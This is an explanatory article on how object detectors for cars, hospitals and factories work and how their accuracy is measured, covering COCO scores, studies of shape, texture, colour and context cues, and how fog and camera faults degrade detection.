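# Object detection in safety-critical systems: reliability under ordinary conditions and under deliberate manipulation

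## What an object detector does and how its errors are counted

Object detection is the task of finding every object of certain kinds in an image and marking where each one is. An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class name, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Image classification is a simpler task that attaches one label to the whole image. Most current detectors are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Carmakers use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, hospitals to mark possible tumours on scans, and factories to find defects or people too close to a machine.

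A detector can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a real object that gets no correct box. A false alarm, or false positive, is a box that matches no real object of its predicted class. Nearly all published accuracy figures come from counting these errors, so they depend a good deal on how the errors are counted.

### From pixels to boxes

To a computer, a 1000-by-600-pixel colour photograph of a street with people on the pavement is 1.8 million numbers, three for each pixel. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector whose stages are easy to follow one at a time.

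A convolutional network applies small filters to the image, layer after layer, to turn the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid of positions (here about 60 by 40). Each position holds a few hundred numbers that summarise the surrounding patch of the image. Training adjusts the filters until the detector's predicted boxes match those in the labelled images, so nobody designs the features by hand.

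The network then places nine reference boxes, called anchors, at each grid position, one for each combination of three sizes and three shapes. The photograph gets roughly 20,000 anchors in total. For each anchor, the network computes a score for whether the box contains any kind of object, and four numbers that shift and resize the box to fit the object better.

Most of these candidates contain only road, wall or sky. Many of the others are duplicates, because one pedestrian raises the scores of many neighbouring anchors. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the best remaining box. In the street photograph, about 2,000 boxes remain. The best 300 go to a second stage, which gives each a score for every class and adjusts its edges again, followed by another round of suppression.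 When one pedestrian walks half hidden behind another, their two correct boxes can overlap so much that suppression deletes one of them.

Many of the remaining boxes have low scores. The engineer who deploys the detector picks a threshold, say 0.5, and the software drops every box that scores below it. Only the boxes that pass reach the next stage, such as a braking system or a radiologist's screen.

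Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector, which selects regions and then classifies them. One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes together. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) divided the image into a 7 by 7 grid and had each cell predict two boxes and one set of class scores, producing 98 boxes in a single pass. Their detector, YOLO, ran at 45 frames a second, compared with 5 for the most accurate version of Faster R-CNN. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres between frames at 5 frames a second and about 30 centimetres at 45. The coarse grid made YOLO somewhat less accurate, especially on small objects in groups.

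The third design, DETR, uses a transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of an image to one another. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, gave it a fixed set of learned "queries", each of which outputs either one box or "no object". The standard setting is 100 queries, according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Training pairs each real object with exactly one query and pushes all the others towards "no object", so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no suppression step. The families have since borrowed from each other. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, presented YOLO26 as the newest of the YOLO line, and it also works without suppression.

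### When a box counts as right

A predicted box almost never matches a hand-drawn one exactly, so evaluators need a rule for how close is close enough. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap in an area 80 pixels wide and 200 high, which is 16,000 square pixels. Together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 16,000 = 24,000 square pixels. The intersection over union (IoU) is 16,000 / 24,000, or about 0.67.

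This box counts as correct at a pass mark of 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as two errors, a false alarm and a missed pedestrian. The same 20-pixel shift lowers the IoU more for a smaller figure. If both boxes measure 40 by 80 pixels, the IoU falls to 0.33 and the detection fails even at 0.5. Redmon and colleagues noted this effect when discussing YOLO's errors, most of which came from badly placed boxes. Each real object can also match only one box, so any duplicate left after suppression counts as a false alarm.

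### The threshold and what it trades

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right. Both depend on the confidence threshold.

Suppose a street contains ten pedestrians. At one threshold the detector returns nine boxes, of which eight are correct, so recall is 8/10, or 0.8, and precision is 8/9, or 0.89. At a lower threshold it returns fourteen boxes, of which nine are correct. Recall rises to 0.9, and precision drops to 9/14, or 0.64. Lowering the threshold finds one more pedestrian but adds four false alarms, and the detector may not return a box for the tenth pedestrian at any threshold.

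Which setting is better depends on how the boxes are used. Four extra false alarms take a radiologist a few seconds to review, but they may cause a collision if each box can trigger an emergency stop on a busy road.

Researchers who compare detectors usually don't know which of these uses a reader has in mind, and a score of 0.5 from one model may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. They therefore try a range of thresholds, from high to low. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) describes how each reduction moves the detector along a curve of precision against recall, toward higher recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve for one class. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP, though many authors call that AP too. In practice, software calculates AP by averaging the precision at fixed levels of recall. The evaluation code in the EasyCV software library uses 101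 levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01.

The two settings above give a rough estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve. By the usual convention, precision at a given recall is the highest the detector achieves at that recall or any higher one. Precision is therefore at least 0.89 up to a recall of 0.8, at least 0.64 from there to 0.9, and in the worst case zero beyond that. The area under these minimum values is about 0.78.

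The AP of 0.78 summarizes the detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a working system uses only one. Depending on that threshold, the system's recall for pedestrians might be 0.8 or 0.9, and AP doesn't show which. Two detectors with equal AP can also perform differently at the threshold in use, because one may keep its precision up to a recall of 0.8 and then drop sharply, while the other declines slowly throughout. Benchmark runs also include boxes that a product would probably ignore. For example, when Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues compared current detectors in 2025, they ran the YOLO models with the customary confidence cut-off of 0.01.

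### Which pedestrian was missed

AP also does not account for how soon the car would reach a missed pedestrian, and for safety this may be its more serious limitation. Suppose two detectors each miss one of the ten pedestrians. The first misses someone 80 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, almost six seconds away, and has many more frames to detect them. The second misses someone 8 metres ahead, little more than half a second away. Both detectors have a recall of 0.9, and each miss lowers AP by the same amount.

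*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that IoU, mAP and recall are not specific to any task. This made them popular, because researchers can use them to compare results across benchmarks, but it also means they cannot show whether a detector is good enough to drive with. Overlap measures may also fail to single out dangerous errors in box placement. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a box that stops short on the side of an obstacle facing the car, which is more dangerous than one that stops short on the far side.

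Several groups have proposed replacements. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) does not count a detection as correct if it places an obstacle's nearest surface too far beyond its real position. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as safety-critical when it is closer to the vehicle than the distance needed to avoid a collision. Such measures apply only to driving and need distances and speeds, which a plain photograph does not supply. This is probably part of why papers on new detectors still report AP first.

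### What 60 AP means

The headline AP usually comes from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, including people, cars and toothbrushes. It has 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images, with about seven labelled objects in each. COCO's main score averages over recall levels and classes as above, and also over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The pedestrian box with an IoU of 0.67 passes at four of the ten. AP50, also written mAP50, is a more lenient score that uses only the 0.50 threshold.

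*RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025), an ICLR 2026 conference paper, reported the first real-time detector to score above 60 AP on this test. The detector, a descendant of DETR, takes 17.2 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-centre graphics card. Its score breaks down as follows, using the size limits listed in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*.

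| Score on COCO | What it covers | RF-DETR (2x-large) |
|---|---|---|
| AP | all ten IoU pass marks | 60.1 |
| AP50 | IoU of at least 0.5 | 78.5 |
| AP75 | IoU of at least 0.75 | 65.5 |
| AP, small objects | area under 32 × 32 pixels | 43.2 |
| AP, medium objects | between the two limits | 64.9 |
| AP, large objects | area over 96 × 96 pixels | 76.2 |

Other real-time detectors score slightly lower. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 for the five sizes of YOLO26, at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds on the same type of card, and *Le-DETR* (2026) reports 55.1 at 6.7 milliseconds on a faster card. More computation adds only a few points. The largest RF-DETR takes 98 milliseconds and scores 61.8. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a detector built on a network of 7 billion parameters, reports 65.6 and calls performance on COCO mostly saturated.

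Much of the gap between 60 AP and 100 comes from the strict IoU thresholds, as the higher score of 78.5 at an IoU of 0.5 shows. At the strictest threshold, 0.95, a box 100 pixels wide fails if it sits three pixels to one side. The score also averages pedestrians with 79 other classes and does not give recall for any class at any threshold. An AP of 60 therefore does not mean that the detector finds 60 per cent of objects or is wrong four times in ten. The rows for object size are more useful to a safety engineer. Detectors do much better on large objects, and people close to a car usually fill more of the image, so the misses should fall mostly on distant people. However, COCO measures size in pixels, so its results cannot be used to confirm this in metres.

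Some of the missing points are due to incomplete labels. If a pedestrian is unlabelled, a correct detection counts as a false alarm and a miss goes unpenalised. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers relabel the COCO validation images, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 40 per cent, from 36,781 to 51,487, partly because the workers boxed individuals whom COCO had treated as a group. Experts who checked a sample of 600 images estimated that the original labels missed 13.1 per cent of the visible objects and the new labels missed 6.1 per cent.

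COCO's labels miss some objects, mostly small, hidden or crowded ones, even though *Microsoft COCO* (2014) estimates that eight workers per image caught over 99 per cent of the object categories present. Noticing that a picture contains people is much easier than boxing every person in it. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on whose class the annotators largely agreed, the number of missing labels fell from 16,219 to 2,685. The new labels changed the detectors' scores but hardly changed their ranking. COCO AP is therefore a fair guide to which of two detectors is better on such photographs, but a poor guide to how good either one is.

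Even the ranking of detectors on COCO may not hold on other datasets. Developers report scores on the same 5,000 validation images that they use to choose between versions of a model, and Robinson and colleagues argue that recent detectors have overfitted to COCO as a result. Their own comparison partly supports this. A medium-sized detector called D-FINE led the older RT-DETR by six points on COCO (55.0 to 49.0), but by only one point when averaged over 100 other datasets. At an IoU of 0.5, RT-DETR was very slightly ahead on those datasets.

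The model that runs in a product can also differ from the one that was tested. Engineers often convert a network to lower-precision arithmetic to make it faster. When Robinson and colleagues converted D-FINE in the obvious way, its AP fell from 55.1 to 0.5, and they had to change the export settings to restore it. YOLOv8, an earlier member of the YOLO line, had a smaller loss that is easier to overlook, from a published 50.2 to 47.3.

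### Ordinary inputs, and the conditions a system is meant for

COCO AP measures one kind of performance, on images that nobody has tampered with. Three terms distinguish the different kinds. Benign reliability is how often a detector is right on inputs that nobody has altered to mislead it. Corruption robustness is how much of the detector's accuracy remains when noise, blur, weather or a camera fault degrades the image. Adversarial robustness is how well the detector performs when someone deliberately chooses the most damaging change they can make within stated limits.

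These figures also depend on the test images. A detector with a recall of 0.9 on one set of streets, hours and cameras may have a far lower recall on another. Safety engineers therefore begin by defining the conditions in which a system is approved for use, such as roads, weather and speeds, or patients and scanners in a hospital. These conditions are its operating domain, usually called the operational design domain in driving. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) gives an example of how the domain affects safety. The paper scores a detector separately on avoiding false alarms that matter and on finding objects that pose a danger. By its reasoning, a detector that does well only on the first could be safe on a highway in light traffic but should not be used in a city, where cars may approach from almost any angle.

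## The cues detectors use: shape, colour, texture and surroundings

A stop sign in daylight is red, has eight sides and white letters, and stands on a post beside a road. Vision researchers call such properties cues, and usually distinguish shape (outlines and the arrangement of parts), texture (fine patterns that repeat across a surface, such as fur or brickwork), colour, and context (everything around the object). In ordinary photographs the cues nearly always indicate the same object, so a detector that picks up most of them can do without the rest. This redundancy is probably the main reason detection works as well as it does.

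Suppose, for example, that one candidate box in a hundred contains a stop sign, so the odds are 1 to 99 before any cue is considered. Suppose also that three independent cues (the colour, the outline and the lettering) are each 20 times as common in boxes with a stop sign as in boxes without one. Each cue that is present then multiplies the odds by 20.

| Cues | Odds of a stop sign | Probability |
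|---|---|---|
| All three present | 8,000 to 99 | 0.99 |
| Two present, one missing | 400 to 99 | 0.80 |
| One present, two missing | 20 to 99 | 0.17 |
| Two present, one pointing the other way (odds divided by 20) | 20 to 99 | 0.17 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector still detects the object when any one cue is missing, but not when two are. A misleading cue, such as blue paint, does as much harm as two missing cues.

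This is an illustration, and a network does not keep a list of cues or multiply odds. Real cues are also not independent, since darkness can hide the colour and the lettering at once.

### Shape against texture

A neural network learns which cues to use, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour. Most of their experiments test image classifiers rather than detectors, and most use photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The results bear indirectly on detectors because engineers often build a detector from a network already trained to classify ImageNet images, and the detector starts with that network's filters. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, is a common choice and appears in nearly all the studies below.

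In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and convolutional networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four networks then assigned each image to one of 16 categories. When people's answers matched one of the two cues, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. By the same measure, ResNet-50 matched the shape 22.1 per cent of the time and the texture 77.9 per cent. The other three networks matched the shape between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent of the time.

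A network can do well on ordinary ImageNet photographs without learning whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain an object's outline. Its five best guesses still included the right class for 70 per cent of ImageNet pictures. When the team repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, the same kind of network managed only 10 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape in 81 per cent of the cat-and-elephant cases, compared with 22 per cent for the same design trained on the ordinary photographs.

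Later researchers found several faults in the experiments with the conflict images. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and carried colour and pieces of outline along with it. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. The percentages also leave out the many answers that matched neither cue, so a network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

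Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) raise that last objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They also asked 88 people to name what they saw in such images. Agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 means everybody gives the same answer. The team then built a new set of 6,000 images that present shape or texture separately, and people agreed much more on those (0.80 for texture, 0.98 for shape). ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the older images but 0.49, effectively no preference, on the new set. The even score partly reflects the choice of classes, because the team picked ten that people recognise by shape and ten by texture.

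Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, those that responded more strongly to shape were more accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and so were those that responded more strongly to texture. This fits the idea that models are accurate because they can use several cues.

### Taking one cue away at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dropped the conflict images. They weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs, measured how much of its accuracy each network kept, and gave twenty people the same task. To disturb the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour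 by converting the pictures to greyscale.

| Share of accuracy kept (%) | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3, a small network for phones | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on pictures with captions | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

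The basic ResNet50's performance fell far more when local shape was broken up than when texture was smoothed, so Burgert and colleagues rejected the claim of a texture bias. Newer training, with longer schedules and more varied alterations of the training images, raised its score on images with broken local shape from 28 to 62 per cent without changing the network's design. MobileNetV3 remained fragile despite a modern training recipe, so better training does not help every network equally. This matters because products often have room only for small networks such as MobileNetV3.

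The 800 photographs were easy ones, mostly those a ResNet50 had classified with the most confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet50 kept on average 62 per cent of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 24 per cent with broken local shape. Breaking local shape still does more harm than smoothing texture, but smoothing texture lowers accuracy a good deal more than it does in the table.

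A more serious problem is that the tests removed more shape than texture. By the team's own measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the original texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. When Burgert and colleagues pasted only the lines of an 8 by 8 grid over an intact picture, the basic ResNet50's score fell to 0.54. The full shuffle lowered it to 0.07, so the false edges clearly explain some of the drop, but not all of it.

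Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the removals on an equal footing. They described each picture with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separate the 16 categories. The separation, J, is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

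damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(clean pictures).

A value of 0 means the categories remain as distinct as before, and 0.5 means half the separation is lost. Jiang and colleagues reduced texture by blurring the pictures and disturbed shape by stretching them unevenly. When the two changes reduced the separation equally, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under stretching. By this measure, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

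The reversal cannot be attributed to the matching alone, because the alterations changed as well. Warping leaves no false edges and keeps neighbouring parts together, so it may disrupt a network less than shuffling does. Blur softens outlines as well as surfaces. In Jiang and colleagues' own check, one of the two measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value under blur. They say their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks and measurements they used, which seems right.

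*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, uses very simple pictures. The training pictures measure 28 by 28 pixels and contain either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, so a network can solve the task from either shape or texture alone. When Kayyam swapped the fillings, the networks classified the pictures by texture. They also did better on pictures with only texture than on pictures with only shape. Kayyam attributes this to the design of convolutional networks, whose filters each cover a small area, and argues that more data will not fix it.

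The experiment supports the preference for texture better than the explanation for it, because Kayyam's plain network without any convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Geirhos and colleagues' repainted pictures raised a ResNet-50's shape choices from 22 to 81 per cent, which also counts against a fixed limit. Kayyam replies, however, that such fixes change behaviour without changing the mechanism and may not last when conditions change.

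### What each experiment measures

The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because the experiments measure different things. Conflict images show which cue determines a network's answer when two cues conflict. Removal experiments measure how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and the others are kept. Two removals are easier to compare when they do the same amount of damage. Kayyam's squares and circles show which cue a new network learns when either would be enough.

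A network can follow texture whenever texture and shape point to different classes, yet lose little accuracy when texture is removed. In the stop sign example, a texture cue worth a factor of 30 would outweigh a conflicting shape cue worth a factor of 20, but without the texture, the shape would usually still be enough. Removing texture is the more relevant test for ordinary use, because objects on a road are much more often plain, dirty or half hidden than made to look like something else. Tests with conflicting cues matter more when someone may alter an object deliberately.

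The word "shape" can also mean either local fragments of outline or an object's overall form. The basic ResNet50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy on objects cut into nine shuffled pieces, which suggests that it recognised the pieces and relied little on their arrangement. Kayyam makes the same point in a position paper, tracing most of the earlier evidence for shape to local fragments of outline. These fragments and surface patterns are both fine detail, and an alteration aimed at one tends to damage the other. Together, these studies indicate that convolutional classifiers depend heavily on both kinds of fine detail and less than people do on overall form, though training shifts the balance a good deal.

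### How detectors differ from classifiers

Unlike these classifiers, a detector has to place a box around each object and handle objects of very different sizes, and both requirements affect the cues it uses.

In *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors*, Cao and Johnson (2021) chose an arrangement of boxes and adjusted the pixels of an arbitrary image until a detector reported that arrangement. The resulting images show what the detector responds to. When the target was a small dog or car, the image showed a fairly complete figure in suitable surroundings, such as people near the dog or a road under the car. A large dog appeared as disconnected parts and patches of fur.

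Such images are open to interpretation, so Cao and Johnson tested the idea on real COCO photographs. They used style transfer to repaint each object inside its outline, left the background unchanged, and compared the output of the detectors RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN before and after. Confidence scores fell for objects of every size, and most for large ones. The boxes were placed almost as accurately as before and sometimes slightly more accurately, perhaps because the repainting sharpened the edges. The part of the detector that names the object therefore depends on texture much more than the part that places the box.

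This suggests that a car's detector would rely on different cues as the car approaches a pedestrian. At 80 metres it would depend mostly on the pedestrian's small upright outline and the surrounding street. At 8 metres the surface of the clothing would matter more. Cao and Johnson did not test this on driving scenes, but if it holds there, an unusual coat would interfere with detection more at close range, when there is less time to react.

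### Surroundings

Detectors use an object's surroundings even when their design seems to prevent it. Faster R-CNN crops each candidate region from the feature map before classifying it. But in the deeper layers, each position in that map is computed from a patch of the image that can extend well beyond the object, so the cropped features include some information about the background.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, measured how much object detectors use context. They first made artificial images divided into quarters, with a pullover or a shirt at the top left and other items of clothing in the other three. In one version, the pullover always appeared with a dress, a coat and a bag, and the shirt with trousers, a sandal and a boot. They compared three small networks. One received only the pixels of the pullover or shirt, another cropped the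 feature map, as Faster R-CNN does, and the third used the whole image, as YOLO does.

| Accuracy (%) | Garment only | Cropped feature map | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No companions | 87.9 | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| Random companions | 87.9 | 86.7 | 83.7 |
| Usual companions | 87.9 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Companions swapped after training | 87.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

The task was trivial when the garment reliably appeared with the same surroundings. When Kayhan and van Gemert swapped those surroundings, the networks that could use them got almost everything wrong, although the garment was in plain view. Real streets are less regular than these pictures, so accuracy should not fall as far there. But relying on surroundings does lead to systematic errors when an object appears in a place where it is rarely found.

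Kayhan and van Gemert blacked out the background in COCO photographs, then restored it a little at a time. The detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 both did best with 100 pixels of background on each side of the object, naming 90.2 and 87 per cent of objects correctly, respectively, and did slightly worse with more. The effect varied widely between classes. Without any background, Faster R-CNN lost 61 per cent on bottles, while YOLOv3 did slightly better on cats and giraffes.

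They also blacked out the object and kept the scene. YOLOv3 was more accurate with the object missing than with the background missing. Both detectors could still recognise a traffic light behind a black rectangle, but their accuracy on dogs and fire hydrants fell by more than 70 per cent. The rectangle still showed the object's size and proportions, so the surroundings were not quite the only remaining cue. A completely black background is also unlike anything in the training pictures.

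A detector that has learned where traffic lights usually hang can use the surroundings to find one partly hidden behind a branch. The same learning could also lead it to draw a high-confidence box where a light is completely hidden, even though the surroundings can't show whether that light is red.

Some associations between objects are one-way. When Cao and Johnson generated 1,000 images for each class, people appeared beside more than a fifth of the beds, but beds rarely appeared beside people. Surfboards appeared below people and umbrellas above them. These patterns come from the habits of the photographers who took COCO's pictures, and may not hold for a camera mounted on a car or above a conveyor belt.

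### Training a detector towards shape

If boxes follow the outlines of objects, a detector might benefit from a network that relies more on shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by building Faster R-CNN on a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary and repainted ImageNet pictures together, then further on the ordinary ones alone. Its mAP50 rose from 52.3 to 55.2 on COCO and from 70.7 to 75.1 on Pascal VOC, an older collection of photographs. A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted pictures brought no gain (51.9 and 70.6), so the improvement came from adding shape to the other cues rather than replacing them.

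Shape ought to be most useful in factories, where many parts are plain plastic, which has almost no texture, or shiny metal, whose appearance changes with the lighting. In *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (2024), Hönig, Thalhammer and colleagues trained three detectors on computer-generated scenes of such parts. In the usual version of these scenes, each part has a random plain colour. In theirs, it has one of 1,226 random surface patterns, so only its geometry is a consistent clue to which part it is. They tested the detectors on real photographs.

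They repeated the comparison with two settings for augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures. The tuned setting changes colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness more strongly than the default. Each entry below gives the AP with plain colours, then with random patterns.

| Parts and augmentation | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | YOLOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain parts, default | 20.2 → 70.1 | 23.1 → 69.5 | 52.6 → 79.7 |
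| Plain parts, tuned | 80.5 → 77.9 | 78.4 → 74.1 | 80.2 → 80.6 |
| Metal parts, default | 21.1 → 23.5 | 15.0 → 13.9 | 25.7 → 41.2 |
| Metal parts, tuned | 46.2 → 46.6 | 41.5 → 44.2 | 53.1 → 56.3 |

The random patterns more than tripled Faster R-CNN's score on plain parts with default augmentation, but lowered it with tuned augmentation. Like the patterns, strong random changes of colour and contrast probably train a detector not to rely on surface appearance, so the patterns had little to add. On metal parts with tuned augmentation, the patterns improved all three detectors' scores slightly. A manufacturer who already augments carefully should therefore expect the patterns to add a few points at most, and they may lower the score by a few.

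### Colour

Networks usually lose little accuracy on everyday objects when colour is removed. The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested recognised greyscale pictures of objects about as well as coloured ones. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, the basic ResNet50 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy without colour, and a version trained with newer methods kept 95 per cent. Jiang and colleagues compared the effects of greyscale, blur and warping on ten networks. Greyscale did the least harm to all ten, which kept between 88 and 99 per cent of their original accuracy.

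Everyday objects such as cars, coats and dogs come in many colours, which is presumably why a network that learns from thousands of examples gains little by attending to colour. In medicine, colour is often part of the diagnosis. Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests of removing cues on five collections of medical images, including stained tissue, blood cells and photographs of skin. Converting the images to greyscale substantially reduced accuracy on most of the collections. The exception was chest X-rays, which are already greyscale. The general pattern held whether the networks were trained from scratch or started from ImageNet training. These networks were again classifiers, not detectors.

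Traffic lights use colour to tell drivers whether to stop or go. *VATLD* (Gou, Zou and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a one-stage detector on 8,334 test images from a public collection of traffic lights. At an IoU of 0.5, AP was 0.75 for green lights, 0.60 for red and 0.56 for yellow. The lower score for red than for green is a concern because missing a red light is more dangerous than missing a green one.

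Much of the trouble came from the training pictures, which contained few very bright red lights, and the detector gave such lights low scores in the test. It also did poorly on dark lights and lights of ambiguous colour, and it sometimes confused the rear lights of cars with traffic signals. Gou and colleagues generated 940 more examples of bright red and yellow lights and trained the detector further. AP rose to 0.64 for red and 0.58 for yellow, and barely changed for green. The detector is several years old and newer ones should score higher, but a shortage of examples in one colour can affect any learned detector.

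These figures compare lights of different colours, so they do not measure how much worse the detector would perform in greyscale, where the position of the lit lamp would still be a clue. The greyscale results for ImageNet classifiers do not measure this effect for road signs or vehicles either. A stop sign can still be recognised by its outline and word, but many other signs share an outline, and colour may matter more for telling them apart.

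### Is a detector "shape- and colour-based"?

That description is about half right for a learned detector, though it would suit a program written to look for red octagons. Burgert and colleagues also removed two cues at once from several sets of everyday photographs. Their networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained, and almost none when only colour remained. The description is therefore right to include shape, as long as shape covers fragments of outline as well as whole forms. Colour is relevant for traffic lights and stained tissue, but much less so for pedestrians and cars. The description also leaves out texture and surroundings, which can decide whether a detector names an object correctly.

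Detectors also differ in the mixture of cues they use. Cao and Johnson tested images they had generated for one detector on others. Images made for RetinaNet gave an AP of 91.6 with RetinaNet but only 59.4 with Faster R-CNN. Images made for Faster R-CNN transferred better to the closely related Mask R-CNN, with an AP of 86.1. An engineer cannot infer a detector's cues from the name of a class or a COCO score, so the practical way to identify them is to remove the colour, smooth the surfaces or blank out the background in pictures from the intended operating domain, and count the additional misses.

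## How weather, darkness and camera faults degrade detection

Detectors usually still work when one visual cue is lost, but darkness, bad weather and camera faults tend to weaken several at once. Thick fog, for example, obscures an object's surface texture, outline and surroundings.

### From the scene to the detector

A camera image passes through several stages before it reaches a detector, and each can degrade it differently. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) distinguish four of these stages in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*.

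| Stage | What happens there | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Light travels from the object to the camera | Fog, snow, frost |
| Lens and sensor | The lens focuses the light and the sensor measures it | Poor focus, motion blur, noise, a damaged sensor |
| Processing | Electronics turn the measurements into a colour picture and compress it | Wrong colours or brightness, compression blocks |
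| Transfer | The picture travels to the computer that runs the detector | Memory faults, bad cables, frames out of step |

Faults from different stages of producing an image can look alike. Blur may come from an out-of-focus lens, from movement while the sensor gathers light, or from noise-reduction software. Blur from poor focus varies with distance, movement smears only what moves relative to the camera, and noise reduction often smooths the whole picture evenly. A detector that copes with one kind of blur may therefore fail on another.

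In the dark, a camera must either use a longer exposure or amplify a weak signal. Longer exposures blur moving objects. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 5 centimetres during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, but only 1.5 millimetres during a thousandth. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise, and software that removes the noise tends to remove fine texture too.

Some image-processing faults harm detection much more than others. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) simulated several of them. Banding across the picture barely reduced AP, but leaving out demosaicing did far more harm. Each point on a typical colour sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and demosaicing fills in the other two. Without it, some detectors could not process the pictures at all. No detector in the study was clearly more robust than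 the others.

### A pedestrian in fog

Fog consists of droplets that scatter light. They remove some of the light coming from an object and add light from elsewhere, which makes everything distant look pale. The usual formula for both effects appears in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), an early source of artificial fog for driving pictures. The share of an object's light that survives a distance d is

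t = exp(−bd),

where b measures how thick the fog is. The camera then receives

brightness = t × (brightness of the object) + (1 − t) × (brightness of the fog).

Visibility is the distance at which 5 per cent of the light remains, so b is about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 150 metres, b is 0.02 per metre. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat stands in front of a lighter wall. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the coat is 40, the wall 140 and the fog 200.

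| Distance | Light that survives | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| 25 m | 61% | 103 | 164 | 61 |
| 50 m | 37% | 141 | 178 | 37 |
| 100 m | 14% | 178 | 192 | 14 |
| 150 m | 5% | 192 | 197 | 5 |

In fog, a pedestrian's outline stays in the same place but becomes fainter. Software can increase the contrast again, but at 100 metres it would have to multiply it by about seven, which would amplify the sensor's noise by the same amount. Fog mostly delays detection until the pedestrian is close. At 8 metres, 85 per cent of the light travelling from the pedestrian to the camera still arrives, but a driver or a braking system has less time to react.

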